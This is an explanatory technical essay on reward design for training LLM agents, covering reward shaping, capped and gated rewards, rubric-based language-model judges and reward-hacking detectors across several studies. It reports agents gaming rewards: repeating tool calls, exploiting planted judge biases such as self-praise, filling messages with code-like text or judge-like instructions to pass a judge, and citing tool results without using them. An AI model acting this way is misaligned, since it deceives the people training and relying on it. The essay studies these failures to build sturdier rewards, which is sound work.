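If each log query earns a reward of 0.1, an agent can collect 1.0 by querying the logs ten times. If the reward ignores exact repeats, the agent can query ten different time windows. It can also open the right log just to collect the reward, then ignore the contents and restart the service.

A crude rule against repetition also penalizes useful calls. Uber's platform counts a call as redundant if the agent has already made the same call successfully with the same parameters. But an agent that requests the invoice page before and after its repair needs the second call to check whether the repair worked. A better rule would count a repeated call as redundant only if nothing relevant had changed since the earlier one.

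Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general way to remove the profit from loops. They cite a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Their solution starts with a potential Φ(*s*), a number that estimates how much progress state *s* represents. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

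F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1, and suppose that raising the connection limit lifts the potential from 0 to 0.5. The agent earns 0.5 for raising the limit, loses 0.5 if it lowers the limit again, and earns 0.5 for raising it a second time. The total is still 0.5, whereas a flat bonus of 0.5 per increase would have paid 1.0. Over a whole run, everything in the middle cancels:

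total extra reward = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero once the run has ended, all runs from the same starting state receive the same total extra reward, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that this also holds with discounting, and that any other extra reward of this kind changes the best policy in at least some environments.

This guarantee makes shaping useless in the simplest form of GRPO, which uses only each run's total reward. Adding the same amount to every run in a group raises the mean by that amount and leaves every advantage unchanged. Shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps. If the potential isn't zero at the end of a run, the added reward does differ between runs, but it then acts as partial credit for the final state, and training may favour runs that leave the system looking almost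 repaired.

### A study of Jira and Confluence tasks

Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, used flat bonuses instead and published the amounts for their most complex reward. They built five synthetic environments that copy the interfaces of Jira, a ticket system, and Confluence, a company wiki. The agent changes a ticket's status, creates a sub-task, creates a wiki page, labels a page, or creates both a sub-task and a page. A program computes the reward from the list of tool calls, without a judge or human labels.

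The reward pays for correct arguments and for a sensible order, in which the agent reads a record, writes the new one and reads again to verify it. It then subtracts penalties and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For the task that combines both products, the amounts are:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five correct Jira arguments | 0.10 each |
| Four correct Confluence arguments | 0.10 each |
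| Reading, writing and verifying in order | 0.15 per product |
| Completing both halves | 0.15 |
| Missing ticket or page | −0.25 each |
| Invalid ticket or page data | −0.25 each |
| Duplicate ticket or page | −0.15 each |
| Call to a tool that doesn't exist | −0.15 each |
| Every call after the sixth | −0.05 each |

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four of the tasks.

| Task | Reward before training | Reward after training |
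|---|---|---|
| Create a page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Early in training on the combined task, the model often read both parent records and stopped. In another run, it wrote the parent ticket in the wrong format, then sent more creation requests in other wrong formats. In a run from late in training, it read both parents and created one correct ticket and one correct page.

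These gains show that the model can fit the tasks it trained on. Each environment has only 6 to 12 prompts, and there was no held-out set. The published training curve for page creation, the task with the largest gain, starts from a model that already scores close to 1.0, so it doesn't show how the gain came about. Vissa and colleagues tuned each reward by hand after trial runs in which training didn't converge, the model hacked the reward, or scores stopped improving too early. They say that tuning by hand won't scale to hundreds of functions.

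Vissa and colleagues' reward for changing a ticket's status failed outright. It gave 0.25 per tool call up to a maximum of 1.0, with no penalty for extra calls, so any four calls earned the maximum. One run called the transition nine times and still got the full score. The checker also compared the model's transition number, which the interface defines as text, with a correct answer stored as an integer, so a smaller model that followed the format missed a bonus. They disclose both faults and exclude this task from their claims.

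### What the cap hides

The cap on the combined task's reward can cancel its penalties, although this reward looks much stricter. The following calculation is not from the paper but uses its published amounts. The positive components add up to 1.35, but the maximum score is 1.0. A run that earns all of them makes six calls: two to read, two to create and two to verify. If the agent creates the ticket twice, it loses 0.15 for the duplicate and 0.05 for the seventh call. That leaves 1.15, which the cap reduces to 1.0, the same score as a perfect run.

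| Run | Sum | Capped at 1 | Sum divided by 1.35 | Positive part capped, then penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six calls correct | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with one duplicate ticket | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The same, with two duplicate tickets | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| No verification | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| No verification, ticket assigned to the wrong person | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
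| No reading or verification | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

(The fifth row assumes that a well-formed ticket with the wrong assignee counts as valid. The last assumes that the completion bonus requires only the two new records.)

The published late run fits the table. It makes four calls, skips the verification and scores 1.00. But one early run scores 0.52, which is impossible if every amount is a multiple of 0.05, so the code must differ from the published table.

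Because the sum exceeds the cap by 0.35, penalties for mistakes don't lower the score until they total more than 0.35. The bonuses for reading and verifying total only 0.30, so they don't affect the score once the arguments are right. They can still help earlier in training, when errors keep the total below 1.

Under GRPO, the clean run and the run with one duplicate get the same advantage, so training does not favour the clean one. Dividing by 1.35 restores every difference between the runs. Capping the positive part before subtracting the penalties means duplicates lower the reward again, but a run that assigns the ticket to the wrong person still gets the full reward. The floor at 0 causes a similar problem for low-scoring runs, because once a run's reward reaches 0, calling invented tools cannot lower it further.

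Checks on the final state can miss duplicates, as in AppWorld. Here the program detects the duplicate and subtracts the penalty, but the cap then restores the lost points.

### Adding, capping, multiplying and gating

Suppose a reward for the invoice ticket has three components: whether the repair works (0 or 1), whether everything else is unchanged (0 or 1), and the quality of the resolution note (0 to 1). Engineers could combine them in at least four ways:

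- a sum with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2;
- a sum with weights of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, capped at 1;
- the product of the three;
- a gate, which pays 0.8 plus 0.2 times the note's quality if the repair works and nothing else changed, and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Sum | Capped sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair, poor note (0.2) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Repair with a side effect, perfect note | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
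| No repair, no side effect, perfect note | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| No action | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

With a plain sum, an agent can make up for failing one component by scoring on another. A perfect note on an unrepaired system earns 0.5, and doing nothing earns 0.3 because nothing else changed. The capped sum has the same faults and also gives the full reward to the repair with a side effect.

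Multiplying the components prevents such trades, but a low score on any one of them can then cancel the rest. A working repair with a poor note earns only 0.2, and one with no note earns nothing. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, multiplying by a factor for company rules reduced hallucination, which suggests that the method can work when the factor is essential. With a gate, only a few required conditions can cancel the reward, and everything else adds a small bonus.

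### Whether more components prevent gaming

Adding reward components deters an exploit only if the exploit loses more reward on them than it gains from the others. Basha's six components did not meet this condition, because five of them rewarded the same useless stub.

In Bera's environment, an agent that writes bad code proposals can score higher by writing none. The final score gives a weight of 0.40 to the diagnosis and 0.20 each to obeying company rules, estimating the damage and proposing a code change. If the agent doesn't propose a change, that component's weight shifts to the other three. The untrained model averaged 0.293 on the diagnosis, 0.983 on obeying the rules, 0.158 on the damage estimate and 0.149 on the code change, for a weighted total of 0.375. With the same averages on the first three components and no proposals, the total would be 0.432.

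A total can also hide which components improved. After supervised training on 40 worked solutions and then GRPO, Bera's model scored 0.758 on three held-out scenarios, which he describes as a 102% gain. Applying his weights to the separate scores shows which components produced that gain.

| Component | Before | After | Contribution to the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.293 | 0.497 | 0.08 |
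| Company rules | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0 |
| Damage estimate | 0.158 | 0.840 | 0.14 |
| Code change proposal | 0.149 | 0.971 | 0.16 |

Nearly four fifths of the gain came from the two structured forms. Bera says this is the kind of skill that supervised training teaches well. The results are therefore little evidence for or against his case for grading steps, and he didn't train a version on outcomes alone for comparison.

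Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. If the tasks compete for effort, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on skills the test leaves out. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage. Measuring more tasks doesn't help if the important one remains unmeasured.

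The comparison with a language model is imperfect. An employee on a fixed wage may still do good work. A model under a constant reward also keeps its existing habits, but it learns nothing from GRPO, so weakening the incentive means giving up some of the training.

In *I²C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the easy components of the reward remain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to investigate network alerts that might signal a DDoS attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. At each step, the model either asks a question about the evidence or gives a verdict. A proposed step receives up to 1 point for targeting important findings, 0.2 for asking a question and 0.05 for the right format.

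Three large models proposed steps for each situation, another model extracted the findings that these steps looked for, and a panel of three models ranked the findings. In a list of *K* findings, the one in position *k* has a weight of (*K* + 1 − *k*)². With four findings, the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1. A step that targets the first and third findings earns 20/30, or 0.67, while a step that targets all but the first earns only 14/30, or 0.47.

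They then tested the agent on 1,400 alerts from a different network. The table gives the F1 score, which balances recall (the share of attacks the agent caught) against precision (the share of its alarms that were real).

| Training reward | F1 | Recall | Precision | Steps per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.236 | 0.455 | 0.159 | 2.0 |
| Questions and format only | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 4.5 |
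| Findings and format only | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 3.1 |
| All three components | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 3.7 |

Without the findings, the agent ran the longest investigations but still scored below the 0.444 of a program that flags every alert. The bonus for questions helped only alongside a component that measured the quality of the questions. The ranking also contributed, since reversing it lowered F1 to 0.749.

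Even the full reward can credit an agent for asserting a finding before it has any evidence, because training never runs the proposed query and the scoring model also reads the agent's reasoning. The reward doesn't penalize wrong or repeated assertions. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't track the number of assertions or test whether higher-scoring questions retrieved more evidence. All the tests involved DDoS alerts, and the agent may have been able to infer some of the answers from the network signatures alone.

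### What a gate costs

Adding a condition to a gate makes reward rarer. Suppose the policy repairs a ticket in 5% of runs and avoids side effects in 60% of those. With a gate on both conditions, only 3% of runs receive a reward, and 89% of groups of four contain no rewarded run, compared with 81% for a gate on the repair alone. Engineers would need groups of 23 runs, instead of 14, for half the groups to contain at least one rewarded run.

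Errors also accumulate across gates. If five gates each reject 5% of good runs, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good runs get no reward. Conditions that a program often checks incorrectly therefore make poor gates.

Summing rewards avoids empty groups, but the signal it adds to them may be worse than none. Suppose four runs all fail to repair the invoice page, cause no side effects and write notes that score 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The note has a weight of only 0.2, but GRPO's division by the spread cancels that weight. The failure with the best note gets an advantage of about +1.70, almost as much as a successful repair would get in a group of failures. On hard tickets, most groups would therefore mainly teach note-writing. Dr. GRPO drops this division, which keeps the signal small in proportion to the weight, but the signal still favors better notes.

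### Repairs that experiments have tested

Wang and colleagues' method tries to use step rewards where outcome rewards provide little signal. The agent plans its work in stages, and programs and a language-model judge check whether it completed each one. Another program looks for suspicious steps, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing. This program can penalize steps but never reward them, so the agent can't earn reward by taking steps just to satisfy it.

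A successful run earns a reward of +1, and a failed run earns −1. Each completed stage adds 0.5 and each failed stage subtracts 0.5 if the run succeeds, but these amounts drop to 0.2 if the run fails.

| Run | Step in a completed stage | Step in a failed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A step in a failed run therefore always earns less than an ordinary step in a successful run. A suspicious step earns at most −1, even if the run succeeded. These stage and step rewards apply only in groups where no run succeeded or at least 75% did. In the other groups, the reward depends only on the outcome, so repeating a command carries no penalty.

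Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software repair for 30 training steps, with and without the check for suspicious steps. The model solved 56.0% of the test problems with the check and 49.4% without it. Without the check, it issued 66.8% more repeated commands than before training, apparently because the judge counted them as testing. When trained on outcome rewards alone, the model improved for 15 steps but fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. These results are good evidence for combining stage rewards with a strict check, but they come from coding, where tests give a clear outcome, and only one ablation isolates the check.

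**Taking the minimum instead of the sum.** *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and those that follow, so a model can earn more by adding easy steps. The paper instead credits each step with the lowest of those scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum is 0.1. Ten more steps at 0.9 raise the sum to 10.9 but leave the minimum at 0.1.

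In their mathematics experiments, training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum step reward achieved results comparable to those from checking final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. Their best model also used final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems. A weakness of the minimum is that a shorter run has fewer chances to receive a low score. An agent that opens the ticket and stops could keep a high minimum, so the reward still has to include the outcome.

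**Testing whether the agent used what it found.** *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes valid calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. When the researchers gave an existing research agent more tools and trained it on format and correct answers, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that would have let it read the pages.

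Their agent must state after each search whether the results helped, and cite the ones it used. It earns +1 for a consistent statement with valid citations and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps. For the second reward, if the agent called a result helpful, the training software replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. The third reward scores the answer, at first mainly for agreement with the cited evidence and later mainly for correctness.

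On two question sets similar to its training questions, a judge accepted 67.2% and 78.0% of this agent's answers, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for the agent trained on format and answers with the same tools. It also did better on all five other question sets. When Ma and colleagues replaced a search result with the single word "content", the older agent claimed to have found the information, while theirs reported that nothing was relevant and tried another tool.

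An agent can still game some of the reward. Even with averaging, it can raise its score by adding easy steps. An agent with one good and one bad citation averages 0, but six more valid citations raise the average to 0.75. The evidence test measures a statement about helpfulness, so it doesn't prove that the answer used the evidence. The test also has a reverse version, in which the software inserts a relevant-looking but possibly false passage and rewards the agent for becoming more likely to call it helpful. For the invoice ticket, the old article recommending a restart is such a passage, and an agent should check it against the logs before trusting it.

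## Language-model judges and written rubrics

A program can check that the connection limit is 200 and that the ticket has exactly one resolution note, but it can't decide whether the note would help the next engineer who sees the fault, whether a reply to an angry customer has the right tone, or whether a refund followed a policy such as "compensate customers only for real losses". Engineers leave these decisions to a language-model judge, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the task. The judge's score is also a proxy, and the agent can influence it directly because the judge reads what the agent writes.

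### From a rubric to a reward

A typical rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also covers faults. Let *w_k* be the weight of criterion *k*, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let *g_k* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Then

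R = [Σ w_k g_k over positive criteria + Σ |w_k|(1 − g_k) over negative criteria] / Σ |w_k|

For example, a rubric for the invoice ticket's resolution note could give +5 for naming the lowered limit as the cause, +3 for stating the old and new values, +2 for explaining how to undo the change, and −4 for claiming a test that the agent didn't run.

| Resolution note | Points out of 14 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
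| Cause, values and undo steps | 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 | 1.00 |
| Cause and values only | 5 + 3 + 0 + 4 | 0.86 |
| Cause, values, undo steps and a false claim to have tested the page | 5 + 3 + 2 + 0 | 0.71 |
| The same false claim, but the judge believes it | 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 | 1.00 |
| Empty note | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 0.29 |

A judge that reads only the note cannot verify that the agent tested the page. The judge needs the log of tool calls, or a program has to check the claim. The empty note scores 0.29 because it contains no false claims, so a rubric with many negative criteria can reward an agent for writing very little.

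### How training finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers systematic preferences, for example for long or flattering answers. Under reward hacking, the bias term rises while true quality stalls or falls. In an ordinary training run, nobody can measure the terms separately, so Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment with a bias that they planted themselves. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks for a single feature and returns 1 if it finds it. The model trains on

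reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature bonus

An answer that has the feature and a rubric score of 0.6 earns 1.1, more than an answer that has a rubric score of 0.9 but lacks the feature.

Wang and colleagues tried four features: particular words, a friendly tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions, with one feature per run. Six of the eight combinations produced reward hacking, in which the training reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were friendly tone on VerInstruct and fixed format on HealthBench. They suspect that the features were too rare in those two runs for the model to discover them in time.

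They dated the onset to the first step at which two quantities had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so it reaches 0.10 once a fifth of the answers earn it. The onset therefore marks when the feature had spread, and quality may have begun to fall at a different time.

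| Dataset | Feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose a policy's first 100 resolution notes include 40 good and 60 bad ones, and a friendly closing appears in 20 of the good notes and 15 of the bad ones. The odds of a friendly closing are 20 to 20, or 1, in a good note and 15 to 45, or 1/3, in a bad one, so the odds ratio is 3. If self-praise appears in 4 good notes and 15 bad ones, its odds are 4 to 36, or 1/9, in a good note and 15 to 45, or 1/3, in a bad one, so the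 odds ratio is 1/3.

Half the good notes have a friendly closing, so training that rewards good notes makes these closings more common even without a bonus. When there is a bonus for them, the policy therefore receives it often. Self-praise starts out mostly in bad notes, whose low rubric scores hold down the total reward even with a bonus, so training takes longer to reinforce self-praise.

Within each dataset, the features with higher odds ratios appeared earlier. With three runs per dataset, both sets would fall in that order by chance about once in 36 attempts. The pattern is less consistent when the datasets are combined, because the highest ratio, 1.09, belongs to the third-earliest onset. Only two of the six ratios are above 1, both slightly, so the results are better evidence that features of bad answers are found late than that features of good answers are found early.

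An IT agent would be most likely to exploit features that careful engineers use, such as quoting a log line or citing an article. If a judge gives too much credit for a quoted log line, training will probably reinforce quoting early, because good notes tend to include one.

After the onset, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with a fixed format. Qwen3-4B had trouble producing that format. When the experimenters asked for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the bonus weight to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on how fast the format spread.

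The trained models then took tests related to their training data. IFBench is a test of instruction following.

| Training reward | HealthBench score, after training on HealthBench | IFBench score, after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score alone | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With a bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
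| With a bonus for friendly tone | 43.2 | – |
| With a bonus for a fixed format | – | 27.3 |

On HealthBench, the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score by 11.3 points compared with training on the rubric score alone, leaving it below its score before training. The bonuses for words and tone cancelled only part of the improvement. On IFBench, all three biased rewards left the model with a lower score than before training.

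A general test didn't always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained on the rubric score alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluating model also favored self-praise. A judge-based held-out evaluation can therefore have the same bias as the reward. The rubric score in CHERRL excludes the planted bias, but it also comes from a judge and can have other biases.

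### Finding the shortcut in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward at each step, but not the separate scores or the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, then counts how often that shortcut appears at steps in between to narrow down when its use rose sharply.

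| Detector | Total error over six runs, in training steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent with a larger Qwen3.5 model | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude models | 269 to 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 on the three runs it flagged | 3 |

The fixed-format run accounted for 82 of the best detector's 120 steps of error. The format spread so gradually that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave dates from step 301 to step 443, a range that includes the detector's answer of 383. The detector was never more than 16 steps off on the other five runs, and it cost about five cents per run. The same model did worse inside Claude Code, which suggests that the search procedure contributed to the result.

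The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 points in training and judged each point separately. A friendly closing looks harmless in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads across answers. Showing the monitor the reward didn't reduce the number of missed runs.

All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. A detector that reported hacking in every log would also have missed none of the six. The two CHERRL runs in which the model ignored the bonus would have been a useful test for false alarms.

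The detector could also get the date right and the cause wrong. With the larger model, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step but described the shortcut as a format template. It described the friendly tone as wordiness. An engineer who relied on those descriptions would have repaired the wrong part of the reward. And the detector read complete logs after training had ended, so its value as an early warning is unknown. (Using a monitor's verdict to penalize runs during training creates further problems, which a later section covers.)

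Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. When they trained with a weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of when scores from stronger judges peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end. Engineers can use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to identify what went wrong.

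### Stronger judges and narrower criteria

A natural response to a biased judge is to use a better one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with its answers graded by either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three larger models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On the model's answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

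The paper compares training checkpoints 25 steps apart. For the criteria that the judge credited at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one, it measures how many of these new credits all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

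An engineer who tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge before medical training began would have seen 83% agreement and might have found that acceptable. By the end of training, the panel considered most of its new credits wrong. HealthBench scores under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their improvement by step 450. Under the strong judge, they were still rising at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

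Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake, illustrated here with the invoice ticket.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the cause and the undo steps, but the note gives only the cause |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The note says the limit is now 200, and the judge infers that the agent tested the page |
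| Credit for something nearby | 29.4% | The note mentions database connections but not the lowered limit |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Yes-or-no questions are not enough to prevent wrong credit, since all of these criteria used that format and the grading prompt told the judge to answer yes only if every part of a criterion was met. Splitting each compound criterion into single facts would prevent the first kind of mistake, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

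Requiring several judges to agree could also help. If three judges each give wrong credit 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time. However, the panel will also reject more good work. If each judge misses 5% of satisfied criteria, again independently, the panel will miss about 14%. But a weak and a strong judge that make the same kinds of mistake probably don't err independently, so the real benefit could be much smaller. This experiment used the panel only to evaluate answers, not to train a model.

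Price is another obstacle. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate that their stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they used for training, so they could afford to run it only once every 20 steps.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

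The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could satisfy by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% went to criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. This evidence is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but that doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences.

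An IT rubric can have the same defect. If its criteria are that the note names a cause, cites an article and lists the steps taken, an agent with the wrong diagnosis can satisfy all of them. The criterion "names the lowered connection limit as the cause" is harder to satisfy by accident than "names a cause", but someone must first establish the true cause of each training ticket.

**Changing the criteria during training.** Yang and colleagues didn't rewrite the rubrics but ignored a random part of each one at every step, so that no trick would always earn reward. They scored all the answers in a GRPO group on the same criteria to keep the rewards comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training for an 8-billion-parameter model.

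| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The method slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the score peaked near 70 in all three runs, then fell to about 46 with the full rubric and about 53 with either level of dropout. Each condition had only one run, so the differences on medical questions could be noise. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, and so did a different method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ.

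Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. A company would also have to exempt essential conditions, such as leaving other settings alone, from being dropped. Otherwise a run that violates one isn't penalized for it whenever that criterion is absent.

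Engineers can also change the rubric itself. RIFL, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, adds criteria that penalize known tricks, so someone must first notice each trick and write a criterion for it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite researchers who argue for updating rubrics during training, because a rubric written in advance can miss behavior that appears only as the policy changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Engineers could combine these two approaches.

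### Reference answers and exact checks

Judging is easier when the judge can compare the agent's text with a reference, and easier still when a program handles everything that needs an exact match. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that does both, for a benchmark in which agents manage a simulated phone's email, calendar and messages. It matches every change the agent makes with a reference list. A program compares identifiers exactly, and a judge compares free text, such as the body of an email. They tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs.

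| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Reference list, exact checks and judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The judge alone had a precision of 0.53, so almost half of the runs it passed were failures. It also passed roughly a third of all failed runs, as inferred from the reported figures. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reference list from that of the exact checks. The list also makes the verifier rigid. An agent fails if it sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference, even if the user receives the same help.

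When Froger and colleagues used the first version of this verifier as a reward, an agent learned to get past its judge. In search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user a message with the answer, so the exact checks have little to examine and the verdict depends on the judge. As training went on, the agent filled these messages with increasingly complex text that looked like code, and the judge passed wrong answers. Froger and colleagues then added a check on the style of the message that did not depend on the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented hacking in later experiments, but they give no figures.

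Similarly, Chan and colleagues' contract agent ended its answers with a line that resembled the judge's instructions. Both agents interfered with how the judge read the answer, so more careful criteria might not have stopped either one. Limiting free text, for example by using separate fields for the cause and the new value, would give an agent less room to do this.

### Rubric rewards in a simulated support team

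The experiments on judge bias mostly use single answers to questions. *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft* applies a rubric reward to agents that do office work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, simulated the customer support department of a computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Agents look up orders, check whether parts are compatible, apply refund rules and write to customers. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one. A language-model judge decides which criteria a run satisfies, and the reward is the share satisfied:

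r = criteria satisfied / all criteria

GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, was trained with GRPO for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 runs per task. It was then tested on 150 held-out tasks, where a run passes only if it satisfies every criterion.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out CoreCraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
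| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain of 11.39 points on held-out tasks shows that a rubric reward can train an agent for multi-step work. But those tasks use the same shop and the same kind of rubric as the training tasks, so a trick that works on the judge could raise this score too. The other benchmarks are better evidence that the agent became more capable. Toolathlon, for example, checks results by execution, so a trick that works on CoreCraft's judge would not help there. The share of Toolathlon tasks the agent solved in all three attempts also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

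The results don't show that the rubrics caused the improvement. Mehta and colleagues suggest that expert rubrics, varied tasks and realistic workflows all helped, but they trained only one model and leave comparisons with simpler rubrics or a check on the final state to future work. All six work at Surge AI, which sells environments like this one and benefits if customers believe that expert-written tasks and rubrics are worth paying for.

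Mehta and colleagues also argue that their judge is reliable because the criteria are specific and factual, but they don't report how often it agrees with people. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason to measure this agreement both before and after training. It is also unclear how much the judge sees, because Mehta and colleagues describe it in one place as grading the final response and in another as grading the completed run. If it reads only the response, an agent could earn credit by falsely claiming to have processed a return.

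The reward formula weights every criterion equally. If a rubric has ten criteria, a run that refunds the wrong customer but gets everything else right can earn 0.9, the same as a run that only leaves out the support team's phone number. Both runs would fail the strict pass mark in the final test, but training would not favor one over the other. Making the correct refund a gate would fix this.

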